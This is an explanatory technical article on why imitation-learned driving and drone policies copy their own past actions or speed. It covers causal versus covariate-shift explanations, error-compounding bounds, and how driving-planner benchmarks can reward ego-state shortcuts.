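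Timeouts give a rough idea of how often this happened, although a car can also run out of time for other reasons. In the empty town task, the main policy timed out on 1.3% of routes in the town where it had trained, 12.7% in a new town with familiar weather, and 4.0% in a new town with new weather. This policy already had a partial remedy, an extra training task of predicting the car's speed from the image. Failures from inertia became more frequent when the researchers trained on more hours of driving.

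Two further observations suggest how the habit forms. An older and smaller network, trained on the same kind of data, fitted only the parts where the demonstrator was stopped at traffic lights. When the researchers trained two policies that differed only in their random seed, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop even when there was no danger. The demonstrations were evidently consistent with both ways of driving, and the random seed determined which one each policy learned.

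A copycat can also fail to stop a moving car, for the same reason that it keeps a stopped car stopped. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into view. The expert brakes at once, but a copycat that has been driving forward tends to continue, and brakes late or not at all.

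### A drone that ignored its camera

The eight-second rule identifies cars that fail to start moving, but not the cause. The policy might rely on the speed reading, or it might misclassify a green light as red. Swapping individual inputs can distinguish these explanations, and a recent experiment on simulated drones used this method.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a four-rotor drone through computer-generated forests. The policy learned from about 5.5 million recorded frames of flight by an expert program, which had information the policy lacked. Its inputs included a camera image with depth, a goal, and the last velocity command sent to the drone. On held-out recordings of the expert, the median error of its first predicted velocity was 0.02 m/s, but it completed none of 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

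Lee then took frames from the expert's flights and replaced one input at a time with the same input from a different frame. The policy's output depended mostly on its last command and very little on the image or the goal. A new image or a new goal changed the output by a median of 0.01 m/s, while a new last command changed it by 0.85 m/s and brought it to within 0.31 m/s of the expert's action in the frame the command came from. For comparison, the expert's actions in the two frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s.

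In the expert's recordings, each command was within about 0.02 m/s of the previous one. Repeating the previous command would therefore have produced about the same held-out error as the policy, so the policy's excellent score was not evidence that it could detect trees.

The obvious response, withholding the last command, is not enough if the policy can work out that command from its other inputs. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026) recommends against giving robot policies in general their recently executed actions, because a policy tends to copy those actions instead of responding to what it observes. But when Lee withheld the last command, the policy switched to copying the drone's measured velocity, which follows the commands with a short delay, so the second condition still held.

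### How one mistake sustains itself

A copycat policy that repeats a correct action does no harm until the situation changes, but it will repeat a wrong action just as readily. Researchers call this latching. For example, once a policy starts to brake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues trace accounts of latching from the steering of LeCun and colleagues' truck, through three later papers on braking, to the acceleration problem in CARLA.

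Imitators copy their own last action because they learn from recordings in which the expert chose the previous action. If an expert driver was braking a moment ago, there was probably something to brake for, so the previous action is evidence about the road and a valid way to predict the driver's next move. In a rollout, the policy itself chose the previous action, perhaps by mistake. That action carries no new evidence about the road, but the policy still uses it as if the expert had chosen it.

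In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

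*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that feedback does not always stop an imitator from wrongly copying its own last action. In the paper's example, one of several buttons is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one and usually presses it. The learner doesn't know, but after each press it receives a signal, which is sometimes wrong, saying whether the button was correct.

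Suppose there are five buttons, the expert presses the correct one 90% of the time, and the signal is right 70% of the time. The learner presses a button at random and the signal says "wrong". The probability that this button is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%. But a learner that treats the press as the expert's reasons differently. An expert would press this button 90% of the time if it were correct, and only 2.5% of the time if some other particular button were, a ratio of 36 to 1 in its favour. The signal counts against the button by only 7 to 3. Putting the two together,

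$$\frac{36 \times \tfrac{3}{7}}{36 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 4} \approx 0.79$$

where the 4 stands for the other four buttons. The learner has just been told that the button is wrong, and its estimate that the button is right has risen from 20% to 79%. It will probably press the same button again, and each press counts as further evidence.

In simulations with five buttons, a learner of this kind could still be pressing its first choice after 2,000 steps, which made it right only one time in five. A learner that treated only the signals as evidence, and not its own presses, matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. The imitator recovered when the signals were reliable enough, but a slight change in their reliability, or in how often the expert erred, could lock it onto its first choice. An expert who makes more mistakes is easier to imitate here, because each press is weaker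 evidence about the correct button.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated running. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner could see only whether it was currently above or below that speed. Adding five steps of history lowered the performance of behavioral cloning, even though the history should have helped the learner work out the target. History did not cause such a sharp decline with DAgger, whose training data pairs the learner's past mistakes with the right response.

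According to Ortega and colleagues, self-delusion does not arise when the observations contain everything the expert knew. If the box is labelled "prize", the model's own choice adds no information about what is inside. The policy must also read the observations reliably. A camera image may show the colour of a traffic light, but if the policy sometimes mistakes green for red, the driver's previous action still holds information that the policy failed to get from the image, and training will still favour using it.

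## Is this a causal error or ordinary distribution shift?

Researchers agree that cloned policies can fail by relying on the wrong inputs, but they disagree about what kind of error this is, and the answer affects which remedy should work. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to a wrong causal model of the expert. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions. Other papers study experts who act on information that the learner never receives. Spencer and colleagues accept that, in this case, confounding can spoil a policy even if it is trained on unlimited data.

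### The argument for a causal error

De Haan and colleagues state their case with functional causal models. Such a model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a function for every variable:

$$Y_i = f_i(\text{causes of } Y_i,\; E_i)$$

where $E_i$ is random noise that stands for all outside influences. In the dashboard example, the driver's braking is a function of whether a pedestrian is in the road, and the light is a function of whether the driver was braking one step earlier.

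The do-operator represents an intervention. Applying $do(Y_i = y)$ replaces the function $f_i$ with the fixed value $y$, which deletes the arrows into $Y_i$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. So $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when $x$ occurs without intervention, and $P(a \mid do(x))$ is the probability when someone intervenes to set $x$.

The probability that the driver is braking when the light happens to be on can differ greatly from the probability when someone switches the light on. In the earlier 100-step recording, the driver brakes for the 20 steps when a pedestrian is present, and the light follows one step late. The light is on for 20 steps and the driver is braking on 19 of them, so $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is 95%. If someone switched the light on at random steps, the driver would be braking on only 20% of them.

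De Haan and colleagues argue that any change in the distribution of states can be modelled as an intervention on the state, so a policy that predicts the expert's action correctly under every such intervention is robust to these changes. They prove that such a policy must have the same arrows into the action as the expert. Intervening on the whole state cuts its link to the previous state and action, leaving direct arrows as the only connections between the inputs and the expert's action. The inputs that still affect the action are therefore its causes.

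The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that the variables have no independence relationships beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness often fails in recordings. De Haan and colleagues tested whether each MountainCar input added information about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. They estimated that the car's position added 0.013 bits, its velocity 0.019, and the nuisance input, which is the previous action, 0.027. A standard causal discovery algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause. Position and velocity are causes, but the previous state and action already determine them, so they add no information. De Haan and colleagues therefore turn to interventions. Their theorem can still hold because intervening on the state removes the dependence on the past that caused the problem.

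The theorem concerns agreement in every possible state, which is more than a policy needs to drive well. De Haan and colleagues also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses no causal graph and trains a policy until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations. Adding the previous action to the policy's input made no significant difference to its rewards, though GAIL needed many rollouts. Practising in the environment can therefore prevent the failure without an explicit search for causes.

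### The argument for covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues object that nothing in de Haan and colleagues' set-up is confounded. By the standard definition, a state $s$ and an action $a$ are unconfounded when

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

The alleged confounder is the previous state and action, and the recordings contain both. Once the learner sees everything the expert's decision depends on, the prediction is the same whether the state is set or observed.

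The brake light helps show how both sides can be right. De Haan and colleagues describe the light as a single input, which is confounded with braking, as the gap between 95% and 20% shows. Spencer and colleagues describe the whole state. If the policy also knows for certain whether a pedestrian is present, the driver's action is fully determined, and it makes no difference whether someone set the light or the car did.

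Spencer and colleagues say that cloning is consistent when the policy observes the whole state. This means that it converges on the expert's policy with unlimited data, provided that the recordings cover every relevant situation and the network can represent the expert. In principle, the two steps on which the light and the pedestrian disagree are enough to tell them apart, because braking for the light is wrong on both and braking for the pedestrian is always right. When a cloned policy still follows the light, Spencer and colleagues blame too little data or a misspecified model, meaning one that cannot match the expert exactly. The policy's few remaining errors then concentrate where feedback makes them do the most harm.

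They support this by cloning experts on standard control tasks with larger networks and longer training, using 25 demonstrations per task. They also repeated the test with the previous action added:

| Task | Expert's reward | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
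| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The previous action did no harm in MountainCar, one of de Haan and colleagues' test cases. This is good evidence that their result there depended on the amount of data and the training method. But the comparison omits their other four tasks, including Pong, where the effect was clearest. Rewards also fell by 17% in Walker2d and 13% in Ant, though they varied so much between runs that these drops may be due to chance.

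### When the camera is sometimes wrong

The requirement that the learner sees everything is hard to meet. Suppose again that the policy detects pedestrians through a camera and the detection is wrong on 5% of steps. When the detector reports a pedestrian and the light is off, the recorded driver is braking about 19% of the time. If someone turned the light off at random, the driver would be braking about 83% of the time when the detector reports a pedestrian, because about 19 of every 23 such reports are correct.

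The equality therefore fails, and there is a confounder: whether a pedestrian is present. This determines the driver's braking and, one step later, the light. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 19% estimate more precise.

Spencer and colleagues count partial observability as one source of model misspecification, alongside poor optimization and regularization. The same failure can therefore go by either name, but the name matters less than whether the expert's response to the same inputs stays the same when the policy takes over. In ordinary covariate shift, the response stays the same and only the frequency of each input changes. Here, the expert's response rises from 19% to 83%, because the light is no longer evidence about what a human driver saw.

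### How fast errors accumulate

Spencer and colleagues start their analysis from two bounds on the extra mistakes a policy makes. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in a run of $T$ steps, the worst case for behavioral cloning is $T^2\epsilon$, while the ideal is $T\epsilon$.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the ideal is 0.1 mistakes per run and the quadratic bound is 10. The bound allows for a policy that never recovers from its first mistake. The chance of making that mistake during a run is at most about $T\epsilon$, or 10%, and it can make up to 100 steps wrong. If the policy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and then gets every later step wrong, it averages about 4.9 mistakes per run, roughly half the bound. Doubling the length of the run doubles the ideal to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40.

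The meaning of the quadratic bound depends on whose states are used to measure $\epsilon$. The bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), counts mistakes in the states of the expert's demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues' first theorem instead defines $\epsilon$ as the error in the learner's own states. The inequality still holds, but it no longer describes cloning, which controls only the error on the expert's states. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the learner's own states gives exactly $T\epsilon$ disagreements. A later theorem in Spencer and colleagues' paper uses the expert's states, as the argument requires.

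DAgger achieves a bound of $uT\epsilon$ by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, where $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover at once, $u$ is 1 and the bound is the ideal $T\epsilon$. If recovery takes 20 steps, the bound in the example rises to 2 mistakes. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, even DAgger can do no better than the quadratic bound.

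### Three regimes

Whether cloning comes near its worst case depends on the problem. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes and illustrate them with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. More data can then push $\epsilon$, and therefore both bounds, towards zero. Spencer and colleagues place the usual benchmarks in this regime, so they think researchers need harder ones.

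In the hard regime, the model cannot match the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The recordings don't show how to recover from those states, so only an expert who answers questions during training can keep error from growing quadratically with the length of the task.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The model still cannot match the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, if only rarely, and no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. Cloning then makes at most $TCu\epsilon$ extra mistakes, or $T^2\epsilon$ if that is smaller. With $C = 5$ and $u = 1$, the bound in the example is 0.5 mistakes instead of 10. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems fall in this regime, but they do not measure $C$ for any of them.

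ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a method for this regime that needs a fixed set of demonstrations and a simulator but no further help from the expert. The learner runs its current policy in the simulator to see which states it reaches. It then retrains on the demonstrations, with more weight on the states that it visits more often than the expert did, and repeats the process. A second version trains the policy so that its next states resemble the expert's, and a third combines both ideas. Under suitable assumptions, the error of all three grows linearly with the time horizon.

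In the brake-light recording, a pedestrian is present while the light is off on one step in 100. A policy that never brakes meets that situation on 20 steps, so ALICE would give the recorded step 20 times its normal weight. With this weighting, the driver brakes in about 83% of cases where the detector reports a pedestrian and the light is off, so the best prediction becomes "brake".

But this reweighting works only if the recordings include, for every step, whether a pedestrian was really there. If the learner can weight steps only by the detector's report and the light, it must give correct reports and false alarms the same extra weight, and the share of braking stays at 19%.

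The paper proves guarantees for ALICE but reports no experiments with it. Spencer and colleagues explain that plain cloning already did so well on the benchmarks that it left no room for improvement. Other imitation methods use a simulator differently. The algorithms in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) start the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so the learner does not have to find the useful states by itself.

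### An expert who knows more than the learner

Some experts use information that the learner cannot recover from its inputs. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drone footage of a highway, which shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights that drivers also respond to.

In the simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. After substitution, the reward is 1 when the action differs from a random hidden bit and 0 otherwise. The driver can infer the bit from the tail light and always scores 1. A policy that copies the driver's actions, given only the positions and speeds, scores 0.5 on average. No other policy with the same inputs can do better, because those inputs carry no information about the hidden bit.

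Here the policy lacks an input it needs, whereas in the dashboard problem it has an input it should ignore. A policy can have both problems at once, as when a poor view of the pedestrian makes the dashboard light more useful for prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when a learner can imitate an expert, given a causal diagram of the situation. By imitation they mean achieving the same distribution of rewards as the expert without seeing the rewards. Cloning works if the learner has all the expert's inputs and no hidden variable influences both the action and something else in the diagram. If the learner has different inputs, it should clone the expert using only a subset of them that accounts for every connection between the action and the reward, apart from the action's own effect. If no such subset exists, no method can guarantee success from the diagram and the recordings'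 general structure alone.

One of their experiments shows that an extra input can do harm even without distribution shift. The learner sees the speed of the car in front and whether a car on the left is braking. The braking on the left depends partly on the weather, which also affects the reward, and partly on a tail light that the driver responds to but the learner can't see. The driver's speed doesn't depend on the weather, but a policy that uses the left-hand car to predict that speed makes its own speed depend on the weather. Its distribution of rewards differed from the expert's by 0.2937, compared with 0.0018 for a policy that used only the car in front.

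The policy's actions affect neither input, so it faces the same inputs as the expert, and covariate shift cannot explain this failure. The experiment used synthetic rewards and a diagram that the researchers knew to be correct, so it shows that a purely causal failure is possible but not that it is common.

Sometimes the probabilities in the data allow imitation when the causal diagram alone does not. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert uses hidden information to choose between actions 0 and 1 and succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that chooses at random, taking each action as often as the expert does, succeeds only about 70% of the time. Always choosing action 0 succeeds 82% of the time, so the learner can match the expert's results without matching its behaviour. To discover this policy, the learner needs a record of the outcome or of a proxy for it.

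### Correct inputs still leave compounding errors

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a version of this approach to long tasks in which a simulated robot walks through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. A policy that uses the compass may learn to turn right whenever it points east, and then walk into walls when the wind changes.

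According to the causal diagram, the learner should ignore the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. Cloning with the selected inputs achieved 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, where they took about 700. With a humanoid robot and runs of more than 1,000 steps, the figure fell to 30.8%.

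In the large maze, the policy followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations did not cover, from which it could not recover. This is the compounding error that Spencer and colleagues emphasize, and it remained even after the causal problem had a solution. Tagor and colleagues got much better results from methods that also practise in the environment. These methods needed both the causal diagram and the practice, and reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

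### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

A hidden variable causes a further problem when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Ortega and colleagues, whose prize-and-frog example appeared earlier, express the solution with the do-operator. If $\theta$ is the hidden variable, $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that follows, there are two ways to update on what happened:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

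$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first is correct when the expert chose the action, and the second is correct when the learner chose it. They differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which is the evidence about $\theta$ that an expert's action would have provided.

Their test case is like the earlier five-button example, but with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, choosing each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner picks a machine at random and wins nothing. The second formula correctly lowers the chance that this machine is the best from 20% to about 8%, while the first raises it to 33%. After three losses in a row on that machine, the correct figure is below 1%, but the first formula gives 67%. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample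 runs, a learner using the first formula played the same wrong machine on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. The learner using the first formula settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while the one using the second found the best machine in all three.

More data or a better network would not help here, because the learner has modelled the expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger loses its advantage over cloning when the learner can predict the expert perfectly, but that the expert's help becomes necessary when there is a hidden variable. They propose letting the learner act during training while the expert, who knows the hidden variable, gives the correct action for each step. This teaches the learner how little its own past actions reveal about the hidden variable.

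Recordings alone cannot provide this training. If the learner picks a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the chosen action does not help, because the hidden variable may have had a different value there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and said it would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

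### When the hidden conditions change

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can see the important variable when it acts but has expert recordings that omit it. Suppose nurses give treatment A to 70% of patients and treatment B to the rest, and the records omit which of two conditions each patient had. If 70% had the first condition, the nurses may have given A to those patients and B to the others. If only 30% had the first condition, giving them B and the others A would produce the same records. A learner that guesses the wrong rule would give every patient the wrong treatment.

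Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the hidden variable does not affect how the situation develops and its frequency in the recordings is unknown. Imitation is feasible if the reward does not depend on the hidden variable and the recordings include every value of it that the learner will meet. A learner that also receives rewards can still reach the best policy when the hidden variable affects both the rewards and how the situation develops.

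### Instruments and noisy measurements

Another group of methods tries to recover the expert's rule from recordings alone by making assumptions about the hidden variable. One method uses an instrument, a variable that affects the suspect input and is connected to the outcome only through that input. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so sales records may suggest that higher prices increase demand. Fuel costs change prices without directly affecting demand, so price changes due to fuel costs show the true effect of price on demand.

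In imitation learning, an earlier state can serve as an instrument. Suppose a pilot corrects half of any deviation from the course at each step, but turbulence jolts the pilot's hand, and each jolt affects two successive actions. If $s_t$ is the deviation and the jolts $u_t$ are independent with variance 1, then

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$$

The jolt $u_{t-1}$ has already changed the current deviation through the previous action, and it also affects the current action. The variance of the deviation works out at 4, and its covariance with that jolt at 1. A clone that fits a straight line to the recordings therefore learns a slope of $-0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4} = -0.25$, and corrects only a quarter of each deviation no matter how much data it has. The previous deviation $s_{t-1}$ affects $s_t$ but came before both jolts, so the learner can use it to recover the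 true slope:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},\,a_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},\,s_t)} = -0.5$$

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) lists a 2022 method by Swamy and colleagues among several that use instruments in this way. That method fails if a disturbance lasts longer than assumed, because the earlier state is no longer independent of it. Shao's thesis considers a harder case, in which the expert can see some of the hidden variables. The policy must then recover that information from its history without also picking up the confounding noise.

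Bo and Ghassami rely on noisy measurements of the hidden variable. In their example, a driver adjusts to the road's grip, but the recordings contain only signals of it, such as wheel slip. A clone that uses these signals may fail on a car with different sensors, but leaving them out causes a different error. Suppose the road is wet 60% of the time, drivers go fast mostly when it is dry, and a fast driver brakes before a bend only when it is wet. Most fast cars in the recordings then coast into the bend, so a clone that knows only its speed will coast too when it is going fast. If someone set the car's speed at random, the expert would brake in 60% of the fast cases.

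Bo and Ghassami's method is designed to learn the second answer, the action that the expert would take most often if someone set the current state. It uses the measurements during training to correct for the hidden variable, and the finished policy does not need them. On partly simulated hospital data, it handled changes between training and use better than cloning did. However, the policy cannot adapt to the road it is on. The method also requires the measurements to depend on the hidden variable and not directly on the recorded state, and recordings alone may not confirm this.

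### What each diagnosis would fix

The diagnoses lead to different advice about what an engineer should collect or pay for:

| Diagnosis | Would more recordings of the same kind help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, but a model that can match the expert | Yes, if they cover the relevant situations | A larger network or better training |
| A limited model, in states that the expert sometimes visits | Not enough by themselves | A simulator, to find which recorded states deserve more weight |
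| A limited model, in states that the expert never visits | No | An expert who labels the learner's own states |
| A nuisance input that recordings cannot separate from the causes | No | Interventions, through a few expert answers or rewards from rollouts |
| An expert with hidden information | No | The missing input, expert labels during rollouts, or a justified assumption such as a valid instrument |

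The last three rows all use expert labels on the learner's own rollouts in some form, so these labels are the safest choice when the diagnosis is uncertain and an expert is available. An engineer can also use them for diagnosis, by choosing a set of inputs that occurs in both the recordings and the rollouts and comparing what the expert does in each. If the driver brakes equally often in both, the problem is covariate shift, and a simulator with reweighted demonstrations may be enough. If the rate changes from 19% to 83%, as in the faulty-detector example, the policy's inputs are missing something that the driver could see.

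## Do learned driving planners react to the road or to their own speed?

Many learned planners react to both the road and their own speed, but for several years the most common test did not show how much they relied on each. A network that received the car's speed and no camera images scored as well on that test as the leading camera-based planners. Newer tests partly fix this problem, but a planner that receives no data about the current traffic still scores high on one of the most popular.

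A driving planner is a policy that outputs the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Besides camera images, it usually receives the ego state, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate, and often a navigation command such as "turn left". *S2Planner* (2026), for example, takes images from three front-facing cameras, along with the car's speed, acceleration, past positions and a driving command.

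### How a recorded drive becomes a score

The older test is open-loop and uses nuScenes, a collection of 20-second recordings of human driving. Its main score is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planner's path for the next three seconds and the human's. Researchers usually report it with a collision rate, the share of proposed paths that would hit another road user if everyone else moved as recorded.

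Look (2026) explains in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* that two versions of the L2 error are in use. One takes the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while the other averages all the errors up to each of those times. Suppose a planner fails to predict an acceleration of 1 m/s². Its path is wrong by 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres at the three times, so the first version gives an average of 2.33 m. The second gives about 1.05 m for the same path, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

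On a straight road, the ego state nearly determines the answer. If $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its acceleration, the distance it covers in $t$ seconds is approximately

$$x(t) \approx v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 30 metres in three seconds. A planner that has to estimate the speed, and puts it at 8 m/s, will be wrong by 6 metres, whereas one that is given the speed but misses a gentle acceleration of 0.3 m/s² will be wrong by only 1.35 metres. The acceleration reading also shows whether the driver has already begun to brake, so a planner can continue the braking without detecting the red light that prompted it.

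### A planner without cameras

In 2023, a small network called AD-MLP matched the best planners on nuScenes without using any camera images. Its inputs were the ego state and the car's recent path. Li, Yu and colleagues objected in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that the recent path came from the human driver and might reveal the path the network had to predict. They removed that input and called the resulting network Ego-MLP, which received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the direction the car faces) and driving command.

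They compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, using the second version of the L2 error:

| Planner | Cameras | Ego state | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
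| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Even a rule that drives straight ahead at the current speed had a lower L2 error than UniAD and VAD when they weren't given the ego state. This is mainly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight.

Researchers had overlooked one way that some planners received the ego state. UniAD and VAD both use BEVFormer, a module that turns camera images into an overhead representation of the scene and also takes the ego state as an input. Removing that input raised UniAD's L2 error from 0.66 to 1.03 m but barely changed how well BEVFormer detected objects. Comparisons between planners with and "without ego state" could therefore be misleading unless someone checked every module.

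### Blank images and altered speeds

Ego-MLP shows that a planner can get a low error without cameras, but not whether VAD uses the cameras it has. To find out, Li and colleagues took the trained VAD, including its ego-state input, and changed one input at a time:

| Change to the input | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
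| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD no longer detected anything, yet its average error grew by only 0.09 m. In a version of VAD without the ego state, blank images raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 m. The cameras evidently provide information that a planner can learn to use, but VAD used much less of it when it also had the speed.

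VAD still made some use of its cameras. Blank images raised its collision rate by more than 60% and its boundary crossings by half. Both rates were low to begin with, so these failures had little effect on the average error over thousands of ordinary moments.

VAD's error grew almost in proportion to the change in speed, as it would if the planner mostly extended its current speed into the future. When the speed was zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, which resembles the inertia problem in CARLA. But a good planner should also respond to its speed, because a car cannot speed up or slow down instantly. The speed test also gives the planner contradictory evidence, so a change in its path doesn't prove that it gave the wrong input too much weight. The blank-image test is stronger evidence because a safe path nearly always depends on what is ahead.

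Li and colleagues also trained a simpler planner with and without the ego state. When the planner received the ego state, training converged very quickly, and the strongest visual features clustered around the car and often behind it. Without the ego state, the strongest features were mostly ahead of the car. This fits Lu and colleagues' account of robot arms, in which the network learns so easily from readings of the arm's own state that its visual part stays undertrained.

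### Checking whether the path stays on the road

Li and colleagues measured how often each planner's proposed path touched a road boundary, a metric they introduced because L2 error hardly penalizes a path that leaves the road. Ego-MLP's paths did so almost twice as often as UniAD's. Three seconds ahead, the rates were 6.60% for Ego-MLP and 3.24% for UniAD.

The new metric also showed a problem with UniAD's final processing step, which adjusts the planned path to avoid other vehicles. The step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the adjustment didn't account for road boundaries.

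In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained their own camera-based planner to also recognise map features. Boundary crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but the L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m. The extra training helped on turns, where the collision rate dropped from 2.25% to 0.78%. However, only 13% of the test scenes were turns, so the average score got worse.

The boundary metric also has a weakness, because a car that stays still never crosses a boundary. VAD therefore got its best result, 1.23%, when its speed reading was zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using several measures together.

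### How the newer benchmarks work

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive appeared in 2024 and took different approaches to the problem. NAVSIM kept real recordings but changed the scenes and the scoring. Its designers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed constant. They also replaced the distance to the human path with a short simulation. As *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, the planner proposes a four-second path once, and a simulated car follows it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version's score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that papers usually multiply by 100, is

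$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms are time to collision ($TTC$), progress along the route ($EP$) and comfort ($C$). A path that leaves the road scores 0. A safe and comfortable path that makes only 60% of the possible progress still scores 83 out of 100, so driving cautiously lowers the score only a little.

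NAVSIM's second version partly checks what happens after the planner's first path. According to *Adaptive-WAM* (2026), it scores the planner again on prepared scenes that start from several alternative positions, and gives more weight to those closest to where the first path ended. It also does not penalize a violation if the human driver committed the same one.

Bench2Drive instead tests planners in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, on 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 42. Every route starts with the car standing still, so a planner can't use its initial speed to predict what a driver would do next.

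Simple ego-state networks scored poorly under these changes. On the first version of NAVSIM, one such network scored 66.4, compared with 83.4 for UniAD, which used cameras. AD-MLP completed none of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

### Driving from memory

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a planner could still do well on the newer benchmarks without seeing the current traffic. They started with DrivoR, a camera-based planner that condenses its images into 64 vectors describing the scene. They stored these vectors, along with the car's position, for the drives in the training data. During the test, the planner received no current images and instead looked up to ten stored sets of vectors from other drives within 20 metres, most of them recorded weeks before or after the test scene.

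The memories show the road layout and how busy a place tends to be, but not where other cars are now or whether a light is red. Löwens and colleagues kept the part of DrivoR that processes images fixed and retrained its planning part to use the memories. The planner still received the ego state:

| Planner's input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego state only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
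| Ego state and detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | Not tested |
| Ego state and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Ego state and current cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

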